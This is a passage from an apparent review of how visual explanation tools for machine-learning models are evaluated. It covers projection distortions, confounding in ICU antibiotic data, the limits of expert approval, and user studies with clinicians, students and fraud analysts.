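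Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any clearly clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. For measurements of 2,638 cells, they constructed a second dataset that had much weaker clusters but produced a nearly indistinguishable map. Earlier proofs had shown that t-SNE displays clusters correctly when they are round and well separated, but a wide gap on the map is no evidence of a wide gap in the data. The problem is worst when all the distances are nearly equal, as they often are in data with many dimensions, such as a student's 20 page counts a day for 285 days, which make 5,700 dimensions.

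t-SNE also hides outliers. It assigns every point neighbours, however far away they are, and so pulls even a very distant point towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how isolated any point can appear. They also mapped 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. The fraudulent records stood out on a map made by principal component analysis, but t-SNE mixed them in with the others. A doctor using a t-SNE map to look for unusual patients might therefore miss them.

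UMAP, a popular alternative, had some of the same faults in Bergam and colleagues' preliminary tests. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) ran UMAP repeatedly on the same data with the same settings and found that the misleading features varied from run to run. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters even when the projection doesn't preserve them. It also cites a warning against selecting dots by region, as ViSFA's users do, without correcting for the distortion.

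Running the projection several times isn't enough to check whether its patterns are real. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some datasets, the clusters changed between runs. On a round cloud of random points, the maps hardly changed, yet they showed dense and sparse areas that were only noise. An analyst who saw the same areas in every run would have become more confident in a false pattern.

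Nylund and colleagues change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points. They plot the median position of each point and can add an ellipse showing how far the point moved across runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced false patterns without making the maps much worse by standard quality measures. Nobody has tested which of their displays helps people most.

### Checks a tool could offer

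The simplest way to check ViSFA's sampling is to draw the bands without it. Clustering 10,000 students takes a lot of computation, but calculating their daily quantiles takes little, since one feature over 180 days has only 1.8 million values. ViSFA could find the groups in a sample, assign every remaining student to the nearest group, and draw the bands from the whole class. In the 100-student example, this would give the correct median of 0.

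If a tool does need to sample, it can draw twenty samples and plot the median of each. The spread of these medians is an uncertainty band, which shows how much the median might change with another sample and narrows as the sample size grows. The quantile bands in ViSFA instead show how much students differ from one another, so they stay wide however many students there are. If the uncertainty bands for passing and failing students overlap heavily, the difference between the two groups' medians may be due to chance.

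Repeated samples can't reveal a bias that every sample shares. In the 100-student example, ViSFA would choose the same 29 unusual students and one of the 71 others each time, so twenty samples would all give nearly the same wrong median. The user also needs to compare each sample with the full class, for example by checking what share of all students made no clicks.

Finally, every band and every circled group of dots should link back to the raw sequences. While testing DeepCompare, analysts sorted film reviews by how strongly each activated one unit, and found that many of the top reviews were in Spanish. They had not known the test data contained any Spanish, and they went back to check the training data.

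## What does a domain expert's agreement establish?

Analysts using DeepCompare discovered Spanish film reviews and could check their finding by reading the reviews. Charts about patients are harder to check, so designers often show them to a specialist and report whether she finds them reasonable. Her answer is hard to interpret because a chart can be reasonable in several ways, and designers seldom report which one they asked her about.

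### Antibiotics and death

ViSFA began as a tool for studying deaths in intensive care. Wang and colleagues used the records of about 14,000 patients, with 1.2 million events and 37 features covering the stay, fluids and drugs, procedures, and laboratory results. Their networks used data from the first 48 hours to predict which patients would die afterwards. Survivors outnumbered the patients who died ten to one, so the team oversampled those who died. They charted a 10% sample.

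Most of the top-ranked features were fluids and drugs, including "antibiotics (Non IV)". The raw antibiotic data showed no common pattern. After ViSFA filtered the events by attention, the patients who died had higher antibiotic levels than the survivors throughout the 48 hours. The survivors' levels first dropped sharply at hour 4, and the other group's at hour 8. After about hour 24, the survivors' levels were fairly steady, while those of the patients who died peaked twice more and rose again in the last two hours.

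One domain scientist was very interested in these charts and thought they helped to show what evidence the network used. She considered the late rise "highly reasonable" because it suggested that the earlier antibiotics had not worked well enough. She also said she could not verify the cause of every change in dosage without further experiments.

Her explanation may be right, but so may a simpler one. Doctors give more antibiotics to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. These invented figures show how that could produce the same chart:

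| Illness | Antibiotic dose | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Severe | Low | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | High | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Mild | Low | 800 | 40 (5%) |

At each level of illness, patients on the high dose of antibiotics died less often than those on the low dose. Overall, though, 24.8% of the high-dose patients died, compared with 12% of the low-dose patients. A chart comparing the patients who died with the survivors would link the antibiotics to death even if they were saving lives, because 67% of those who died had received the high dose, compared with 46% of the survivors.

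A treatment can look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to receive it, which medical researchers call confounding by indication. Tagami, Matsui and colleagues (2016), in *Early antibiotics administration during targeted temperature management after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, found a case of this among 2,803 patients whom Japanese hospitals had cooled after a cardiac arrest. Within 30 days, 35.1% of those given early antibiotics had died, compared with 30.3% of the rest. But the patients given antibiotics were much sicker to begin with. For example, 23.4% of them needed a machine to oxygenate their blood, compared with 9.6% of the others. When Tagami and colleagues matched 802 pairs of similar patients, mortality was lower with antibiotics (29.9%) than without (33.0%), and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

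The same problem affects the database that ViSFA's records came from. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* (Yayan and Rasche, 2026) studied 7,569 patients in the latest version of that database. Of those who received antibiotics within three hours of entering intensive care, 26.1% died, compared with 21.5% of those who received them later. Yayan and Rasche had no measure of how ill the patients were, and they interpret early treatment as a probable sign of urgency rather than a cause of death.

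The domain scientist's approval doesn't show which of these explanations is right, partly because the opposite pattern would also have been easy to explain. If the survivors had received more antibiotics, a doctor could have said that the drugs saved them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check supports an explanation only if it could also have refuted it. Asking an expert to comment on a finished chart rarely meets that standard.

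### What an expert might be agreeing with

An expert who nods at the antibiotics chart could be accepting any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | In the antibiotics example | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is in the data | Patients who died received more antibiotics | Add up the doses in the full records |
| The model uses the pattern | The predicted risk depends on the antibiotic values | Change the values and run the model again |
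| The pattern is medically true | A late rise in dose means that treatment is failing | Compare equally ill patients, or run a trial |
| The display is useful | The chart helps a doctor notice or decide something | Compare doctors with and without it |

Medical training helps most in judging the third claim, and even there it mainly shows whether the claim fits what doctors already believe. It doesn't help with the second, because nobody can tell from a chart whether a network uses the pattern shown. The domain scientist's comments touched on several of these claims. Her remark about the late rise was medical. When she commented on the network's evidence, she assumed that the attention weights were faithful. Her hope that the charts might reveal critical moments in treatment was about their usefulness.

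### Three other evaluations

Medical experts helped design RetainVis. They led the choice of research questions, and the whole team met weekly. But the case study follows a fictional analyst, Jane, who confirms many things doctors already know about heart failure, such as its links with high blood pressure and age.

Kwon and colleagues also checked the codes with the highest contribution scores against the medical literature. They counted hypertension in the model's favour because it can cause heart failure, and bisoprolol and aspirin because doctors prescribe them to treat or prevent heart disease. By these standards, almost any code connected with the heart would have counted as support.

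Two medical experts' comments on the display were more informative, because they contradicted the designers. Kwon and colleagues had believed more information would make diagnoses more precise. One expert replied that every contribution score gave doctors another thing to check, which might slow them down. The other found some charts unintuitive and hard to read at first sight. Both wanted a tool that acted more like a colleague, raising a few points for discussion and justifying them only on request. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the full tool suited researchers and that clinicians needed a simpler one. This feedback concerned only the fourth claim, usefulness, but it could have changed the design.

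The prototype network ProSeNet had a much briefer check. Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, trained it on 87,000 heartbeats and obtained 23 prototypes. They write that two independent cardiologists verified that it had learned something meaningful, but they don't report what they asked the cardiologists or whether the two ever disagreed. Each prototype is a real heartbeat from the dataset, and at least two cardiologists had already labelled every heartbeat in it, so the new cardiologists may mainly have confirmed the existing labels.

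The same paper contains a better test of agreement, using restaurant reviews and ordinary readers. Participants saw a review and three prototypes, one that the model rated most similar and two chosen at random. They picked the one with the most similar sentiment, or "none of the above". Excluding questions where "none of the above" was the most popular answer, the model's choice matched the most popular answer 61.8% of the time, and individual participants' choices matched that answer 66.7% of the time. This test could have shown that the model disagreed with people, and the participants' rate shows how much agreement to expect. A similar test with heartbeats would have been far more convincing than the cardiologists' general approval.

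*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, October 2026) reports its expert evaluation in more detail. The tool explains a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, not a sequence model, but its evaluation is typical of visual analytics. It shows rules extracted from the forest beside the scores of three attribution methods, so that users can see where they conflict. The paper tests the tool on 2,148 events from five months of cloud data. The forest had to predict whether ice appeared in a weather model's output, in the observations or in both.

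Three specialists took part, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data. Each had a single session, thinking aloud while interpreting the charts, then rating and discussing the tool. All three agreed that they could identify the important features and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorology specialist found it hardest to connect the rules with the scores.

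The answers about understanding are useful because they were unflattering. In their answers about trust, the participants only forecast their own behaviour, and no one tested whether they would reject a bad prediction. Three people are also too few to represent a profession. If only 37% of specialists agreed with a statement, three chosen at random would still all agree about one time in twenty. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call the study preliminary and say that it needs more meteorologists and a comparison with other tools.

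### When approval misleads

An explanation can win over experts by becoming less faithful. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied a network that recommends insulin doses. Like LIME, their explanation method fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered data, in this case a weighted sum of features and pairs of features. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team turned their objections into rules, such as that a rise in blood glucose should not count towards a lower dose. The method then looked for the weights that minimised

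misfit to the network's outputs + λ × violation of the medical rules

where λ sets how strictly to enforce the rules. The team continued until the specialists agreed that the explanations made medical sense.

Suppose a weight of −0.4 best fits the network for some feature, but by medical knowledge the weight should not be negative. If the method minimizes the misfit (a + 0.4)² plus λ times the violation, which is a² for any negative weight a, the minimum is at a = −0.4 / (1 + λ). With λ = 3, the method reports −0.1. The display now shows a quarter of the effect, although the network still responds as strongly as before, in a direction that doctors would consider wrong.

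In a blinded comparison on 40 cases, specialists judged 52.5% of the original explanation items fully correct, and 74.3% after the team added the rules. The insulin network was the same in both versions. The rules might do no harm where several sets of weights fit the network almost equally well, because the method could then choose the most sensible set with little loss of fit. Testing this would require comparing the misfit with and without the rules, because the specialists' ratings don't measure misfit.

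Experts can also reject a faithful explanation because the model is bad. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than those without. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients faster and more aggressively, but a doctor who relied on the model might have sent such a patient home. A faithful chart would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and doctors would object. If designers counted that objection against the chart, they would have a reason to hide the model's fault.

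An expert's agreement can mislead even when a variable's importance score is correct. In Gennatas and colleagues' data, a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood was the most important variable both for a model predicting death and for clinicians judging risk, so a chart ranking the variables would have looked right. But 54% of patients had no measurement and were assigned the average, 332.6, and 94% of those patients did not have a breathing tube. The model used the measure largely to tell who had a tube, while the clinicians interpreted it as a sign of lung function.

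For these reasons, an objection is often more informative than approval. Suppose half of all displays have a hidden problem in the data, the model or the explanation, and a doctor objects to 20% of those and to 10% of the rest. Her approval lowers the chance of a problem only from 50% to 47%, but her objection raises it to 67%.

### What experts notice

The best argument for expert review is that specialists catch mistakes no one has thought to measure. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples from a New York hospital. The models used the drugs given in the emergency department to predict which patients would be admitted, so that staff could prepare a bed early. The team included a doctor, and its charts grouped patients by the drugs that had determined each prediction.

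On the first dataset, with 5,980 patients, their neural network had an AUROC of 0.80. On a larger one, with 154,580 patients, the score was only 0.68. The charts showed a single group of 62,776 patients, about half of the test data, who had received no drugs at all. The next largest group had 2,011. As 11,394 of the patients without drugs had been admitted to hospital, the team suspected that the system had failed to record some prescriptions. The first dataset had contained no such patients, and without them the best score on the new one returned to 0.80. (This fits a recording error but doesn't prove one, because leaving out patients who are hard to predict also raises the score.)

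Adding diagnoses raised the AUROC to 0.88, but the charts showed that diagnoses had replaced drugs in almost all the explanations. The team realised that this made the model useless, because doctors settle the final diagnosis at about the time they decide whether to admit the patient. The model was therefore relying on a decision they had already made. The team preferred the model that used only drugs, despite its lower AUROC.

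Krause and colleagues call this kind of review "semantic validation" and define it as checking whether a model's decisions are plausible to experts. Their examples support a narrower use, in which a doctor's knowledge raises a suspicion. The team can then test it without relying on the doctor's judgment, by counting patients or checking when doctors enter a diagnosis.

Gennatas and colleagues made the search for such suspicions systematic. From 24,508 intensive-care cases they extracted 126 short rules, each describing a group of patients by a few variables, such as age and a score for depth of coma. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of death compared with that of all patients, without seeing how many had died. This took them 41 minutes on average. The team ranked the groups by risk in two ways and computed

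disagreement = rank by actual death rate − rank by clinicians' ratings

Groups that the clinicians considered riskier generally had higher death rates. But the clinicians ranked one group with very low coma scores 43 places higher than its rank by death rate. The database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness staff could not test. Among patients with low scores, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without. The database's maintainers confirmed the miscoding, which most earlier research had ignored.

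Clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 and underestimated that of high urea or bilirubin in the blood, but their judgements contained information that the original data lacked. When Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules with the largest disagreements, the model did worse on test patients from the same dataset but better on a recoded version of it and on patients from later years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, however, made the model worse. Expert agreement, when measured in this way, gives some indication of which patterns will hold in later data.

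### Better ways to ask

That study's most important feature is that the clinicians committed to their answers first. Before showing several doctors any chart, ViSFA's designers could have asked them whether patients who die receive more antibiotics than survivors, when the difference appears, and why. A doctor who answered "more, because they are sicker" would have raised the problem of confounding at the start. Because experts can validly disagree, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends allowing for several acceptable explanations when scoring such answers, instead of a single reference answer.

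Another way to make disagreement possible is to hide the real chart among false ones. Researchers could shuffle the labels "died" and "survived" nineteen times, draw a chart each time, and ask a doctor to pick out the twentieth, which has the true labels. She would succeed by luck only 5% of the time. This tests whether the pattern is in the data. To test whether her approval depends on the network, they could also show her charts from a copy with scrambled weights and ask if they seem equally reasonable.

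Planted errors test whether experts can use a display to find problems in a model. A team might copy the patient records, assign the lowest coma score to every patient with a breathing tube, and train a network on the result. Some doctors would look for errors using the display, and others using ordinary tables. Both groups would also need to review a network trained on the unaltered records, because a doctor who objects to everything will find every planted error.

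He and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to sham explanations. For ten patients, they randomly reassigned the contribution scores to different features and had experts confirm that none of the results made medical sense. They then showed these explanations to clinicians beside the usual dose recommendation, without telling them anything was wrong. The benefit of the explanations, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior doctors. This suggests that the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations, but that some did not dismiss nonsensical ones. If an explanation made medical sense but was wrong about the network, even experienced doctors could not detect the error without testing the explanation against the model.

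Finally, the experts should come from outside the design team and not know which version they are judging. The doctors on the RetainVis and New York teams were well placed to find problems, but they were co-authors and so poorly suited to evaluating their own tools. Strong studies are still rare. In medical imaging, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

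## Do these tools improve understanding, decisions or models?

A doctor can like a chart and feel surer of her judgement because of it, yet treat her patients no better. Studies of visual tools measure several outcomes, and readers can easily mistake success on one for success on another. For the intensive-care mortality model, the outcomes would be:

| Outcome | What researchers would ask or measure |
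|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the doctor find the charts clear and useful? |
| Confidence | How sure is she of her own decisions? |
| Predicting the model | Can she guess what risk the model will give a new patient? |
| Finding errors | Can she explain why it gave a patient the wrong risk? |
| Decision quality | Are more of her treatment decisions right? |
| Model accuracy | Does the model predict better after someone has used the charts to change it? |

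*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which how well people predicted a model's output using explanations did not indicate whether the explanations would help them with a real task. It also cites experiments in which people's confidence was unrelated to their performance.

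A result also depends on what researchers compare the tool with. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists looked at records of past operations and judged whether a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall too low. They did better with a system that showed a predicted risk and an explanation than with their own knowledge alone. But the study didn't test the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Suppose doctors judge 70% of patients correctly on their own, 80% with a model's predictions, and 80% with both predictions and explanations. A study that left out the predictions-only test could not show that the whole gain came from the predictions.

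### Finding a model's errors

DeepSeer has the strongest result of any sequence tool. Wang, Huang and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students with some experience of machine learning, and gave half of them DeepSeer and half LIME. Both groups could also search and filter the training and test data. Each student examined one of two recurrent networks, either one that sorted Quora questions into sincere and insincere or one that sorted news articles into four topics. The students had 30 minutes to write down what they had learned about the network, its faults and possible improvements, and then 10 minutes to explain five of its mistakes.

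| | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Mistakes explained correctly, out of 5 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per student | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median out of 7 | 5 | 4 |

These differences are too large to attribute to chance, even with only 14 students per group. One DeepSeer user noticed that the network first classified an article as sport at the word "football", then switched to world news at "UK" and stayed there. No LIME user described anything similar, since LIME scores each word separately. The two groups took equally long, but the time limits could have hidden a difference, because both groups used about 28 of the 30 minutes and 9 of the 10 allowed.

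The marking may have favoured DeepSeer. Two of its designers worked out the cause of each mistake from the network's hidden states and the training data, then checked whether the students' explanations agreed with theirs. DeepSeer's users may have scored well partly because they, unlike LIME's users, had seen a simplified version of the hidden states the markers used. The first task may also have favoured DeepSeer because it was about the network as a whole, while LIME explains one prediction at a time.

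It is unclear which part of DeepSeer helped. All 14 of its users found the word-by-word predictions useful, but only 11 said the same of the diagram of abstract states, one of the tool's main new features. Adding word-by-word predictions to the LIME interface would show whether people need the diagram. All the participants knew some machine learning, so the results may not apply to doctors or mechanics.

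### What users prefer

*VIME* (Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that draws a model's behaviour as bands flowing from one time step to the next. Users build what-if scenarios by choosing features and values. Fourteen graduate students compared VIME with a version of Google's What-If Tool to which the team had added attribution scores for each time step. After every student had recreated the same scenario in both tools, 12 of the 14 chose VIME for exploring the model freely.

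One of the set scenarios exposed a serious fault in a model of drivers at an intersection. The model predicted that cars could enter at more than 50 miles an hour and stop completely before leaving. VIME showed that the data contained only 15 cases of drivers stopping at that point, so the model had little to learn from.

Das Antar and colleagues did not measure times or count errors, so the students' choice shows which tool they preferred, but not whether it helped them find more faults or find them faster. The models were Bayesian networks, which work with explicit probabilities, and their sequences had only four or five steps. A diagram of a 48-hour hospital stay would be about ten times as long and might be much harder to read.

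Ratings are even weaker evidence when everyone uses the same tool. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, on tabular data with ten novices and ten experts in machine learning. At least 80% of participants completed each task, but the tasks were to open the explanation screen and to produce, interpret and compare charts.

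Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that the system was predictable. But every participant saw explanations, so the study had no group without them for comparison. Novices trusted the system more than experts did, and experts were more critical of missing detail. Novices may have given high ratings partly because there was little they could check.

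### Choosing similar examples

In ProSeNet's test with restaurant reviews, the prototype that the model rated most similar matched readers' most popular choice 61.8% of the time. The test included 70 questions, with about 12.5 valid answers to each. It excluded people who failed attention checks or disagreed with the majority on more than half of their questions.

The designers then went through the questions where the model and the majority disagreed. They replaced 13 prototypes, deleted five and retrained the model. In a second round, the model's agreement with the majority rose to 68.2%, while its accuracy on reviews hardly changed.

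The rise of 6.4 points is fewer than five questions out of 70, and two rounds could easily differ by that much by chance. Individual participants also agreed with the majority more often in the second round (69.8% versus 66.7%), so the second-round questions may have been easier.

Even a larger rise would show only that people's judgments of similarity matched the model's. Participants could answer every question without knowing a model existed, because nobody asked them what it would predict or why. To test their understanding, researchers could show them a new review with its prototypes and similarity scores and ask them to guess the model's prediction. They could then change a few words of the review and ask what the model would predict now.

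The evaluation of ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence to a prototype, came closer to such a test. Its designers surveyed 111 people, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. On questions like ProSeNet's, participants agreed more often with ProtoryNet's choice of prototype than with ProSeNet's. The designers then taught each participant how one of the two models worked, showed them three wrong predictions, and asked which prototype had caused each error. Technical participants did better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was not statistically significant for non-technical participants.

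Some of these questions needed little understanding of the model. In one example, ProtoryNet labelled an angry review of a garage as positive. It matched the final word, "Unbelievable!", to the prototype "but eh", which had a sentiment score of 0.683 on a scale where 1 is positive. The other two prototypes scored 0.005 and 0.198, so participants could answer correctly by picking the highest number. In the corresponding ProSeNet question, they had to compare three prototypes that were each several sentences long. ProtoryNet's advantage may therefore come from giving participants less to read, which is a benefit, rather than from helping them understand how the model works.

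### Trusting charts too much

Several studies cited by Kaur et al. (2024) found that people over-trust and misuse interpretability tools, and misjudge their data and models despite the extra information. An experiment with 11 data scientists at a large technology company shows how this can happen. They used one of two popular explanation tools to examine a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

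The researchers planted four faults in the data used with 11 data scientists, and most participants missed or accepted each one. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the person's age with the average, 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. A chart showed the jump, but only four participants questioned it. Another didn't know why 38 should matter so much, but accepted it because the chart clearly showed it. The researchers also split one job category into three with similar names, included education twice, and divided working hours into arbitrary ranges. Between one and three participants noticed each of these faults. Yet on average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

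Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

The experiment had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made people less careful. They might have missed just as many faults in a plain table. But it does show that a user's confidence is poor evidence that she has read a chart critically. A jump at one age is simpler than most of what ViSFA displays, and ViSFA's intended users know less about models than these participants did.

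### Treatment decisions in intensive care

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received advice from a version of the AI Clinician, which learns from past patients which treatments were followed by survival. Every four hours, it uses measurements such as vital signs and blood tests to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The AI Clinician isn't a deep sequence model, but the clinicians faced the kind of decision that a hospital sequence tool is supposed to support.

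Each clinician decided on four patients from real records, with more help each time:

- no advice
- a written recommendation
- the recommendation and a chart of the five features that best explained the patient's state
- the recommendation and a chart comparing five possible treatments

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation.

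With 24 decisions per version, that is ten against eight. By the usual statistical rules, researchers would need about 460 decisions per version to reliably detect a true difference of this size, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the charts on agreement. Participants also always saw the versions in the same order, so they may have rated the charts higher partly because they had become more familiar with the system.

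More agreement would not necessarily have meant better treatment. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the system disagreed with what most doctors had done, and nobody knew which treatment was best. The records show only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, not of the alternatives.

Another problem was that the feature chart showed why a patient belonged to a state, but not why patients in that state should get more fluid, which is what clinicians wanted to know. The researchers had made the chart by training a separate classifier for each state and explaining that classifier with SHAP. One clinician rejected the advice because they could not see why low blood urea would call for fluids rather than vasopressors. Another had expected the system to rely on a pressure reading and spent extra effort guessing where its advice came from.

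Recordings of the clinicians thinking aloud showed behaviour that the agreement rate missed. Seven of the 24 never let the system affect their decisions, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. Three either followed it completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they already were. The other twelve negotiated, and in 14 of their 36 decisions with the system they agreed with its advice on fluids or vasopressors but not both. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to examine the patient, for example with ultrasound, to see whether more fluid would help. A tool could be valuable if it prompted such an examination at the right moment, but a study that records only the chosen treatment would not detect this.

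### Reviewing purchases for fraud

Decisions about fraud are easier to evaluate, because the retailer eventually finds out which purchases were fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional analysts reviewed online purchases for which a retailer's model, a random forest, gave uncertain predictions. The analysts could see each customer's payment history. They were right about 62.0% of purchases when they saw only the transaction details, and 51.0% when they also saw the model's risk score. When they saw an explanation of the score as well, they were right about 56.5% to 59.7%, depending on the explanation method.

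Analysts seem to do better with explanations than with the score alone, but worse than with the transaction details alone. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real review queue, so analysts who relied on their experience would have approved too many.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used 500 purchases for each version of the display, kept the real fraud rate, and showed each analyst only purchases he or she had not seen before. They also let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two control versions showed fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

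Accuracy is a bad measure at this fraud rate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, this is

loss = (0.8 × legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

where each term is an amount in dollars. A legitimate purchase of $100 counts as $400, because the customer is expected to bring in another $300 later. Blocking it costs $80 on average, since many customers pay another way or come back. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300. If all purchases were the same size, approving everything would lose 13.2% of the possible revenue, despite the 85% accuracy.

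| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 12% |
| Transaction and risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 24% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 33% |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 36% |
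| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | about as with the score |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | about as with the score |

The risk score made the analysts faster, mainly because they passed on fewer cases, each of which counts as ten extra minutes. Adding genuine explanations slowed them down again and made them more confident, but did not significantly change the losses. Analysts using LIME had the highest confidence and accuracy but also the largest loss. The difference in losses could be due to chance.

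The fake explanations are the most useful part of the design. The analysts rated the quality of the information in them much lower, so they recognised that something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good as with the genuine explanations. If the analysts had needed and used information from the genuine explanations, replacing them with nonsense should have made the decisions worse.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. The team also tested the displays one after another, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the analysts learned to ignore explanations over time, which would make the fake ones look less harmful. Mixing the displays in random order would have avoided this. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations directed their attention to parts of the data. They wanted more context, such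 as how the highlighted features related to their own past decisions, and an interface that put the relevant details first so they didn't have to search the whole screen.

### Results by outcome and baseline

| What the researchers tested | Participants | Baseline | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeer | 28 graduate students | LIME | Mistakes explained, out of 5 | 4.3 against 1.9 |
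| VIME | 14 graduate students | Extended What-If Tool | Preference | 12 chose VIME |
| ProtoryNet | 111 technical and non-technical people | ProSeNet | Finding the prototype to blame | Better for technical people, unclear for others |
| Feature chart for sepsis | 24 clinicians | Written recommendation | Agreement with the system | About 42% for both |
| Fraud explanations | 3 analysts | Risk score alone | Revenue lost | 9.7% to 11.6% against 8.9%, not significant |

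The clearest gains appeared in studies that compared one explanation tool with another on questions about the model. Studies found no benefit when professionals made decisions in their own field and the baseline was the same advice without the explanation. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that visual tools help people debug models but not make decisions. DeepSeer is an interactive tool built for recurrent networks, and its users had half an hour to explore. The clinicians and fraud analysts saw small, fixed charts of other kinds of model while they worked. DeepSeer might have helped them more than those charts did, or a simple chart might have helped the students as much as DeepSeer did.

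To separate these explanations, researchers could give doctors an interactive tool for the mortality model and ask them to find faults planted in the model, then to decide when to rely on its predictions for patients whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Other doctors would do both tasks with only the predictions. If the tool helped only with finding faults, differences in users, models or charts could not explain the result.

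Whether these tools lead to more accurate models is harder to judge, because none of the studies in the table measured it. ViSFA's charts were clearer after retraining, and the average risk was higher after RetainVis's steering, but neither result measures accuracy. Editing ProSeNet's prototypes raised its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. DeepSeer's participants suggested many improvements, such as adding attention so that the network would remember earlier words. The markers counted a suggestion as useful if it addressed a cause of the mistakes and used a method that machine-learning researchers generally accept. A direct test would be to carry out the suggestions from both groups, retrain the networks, and compare their accuracy on new text.
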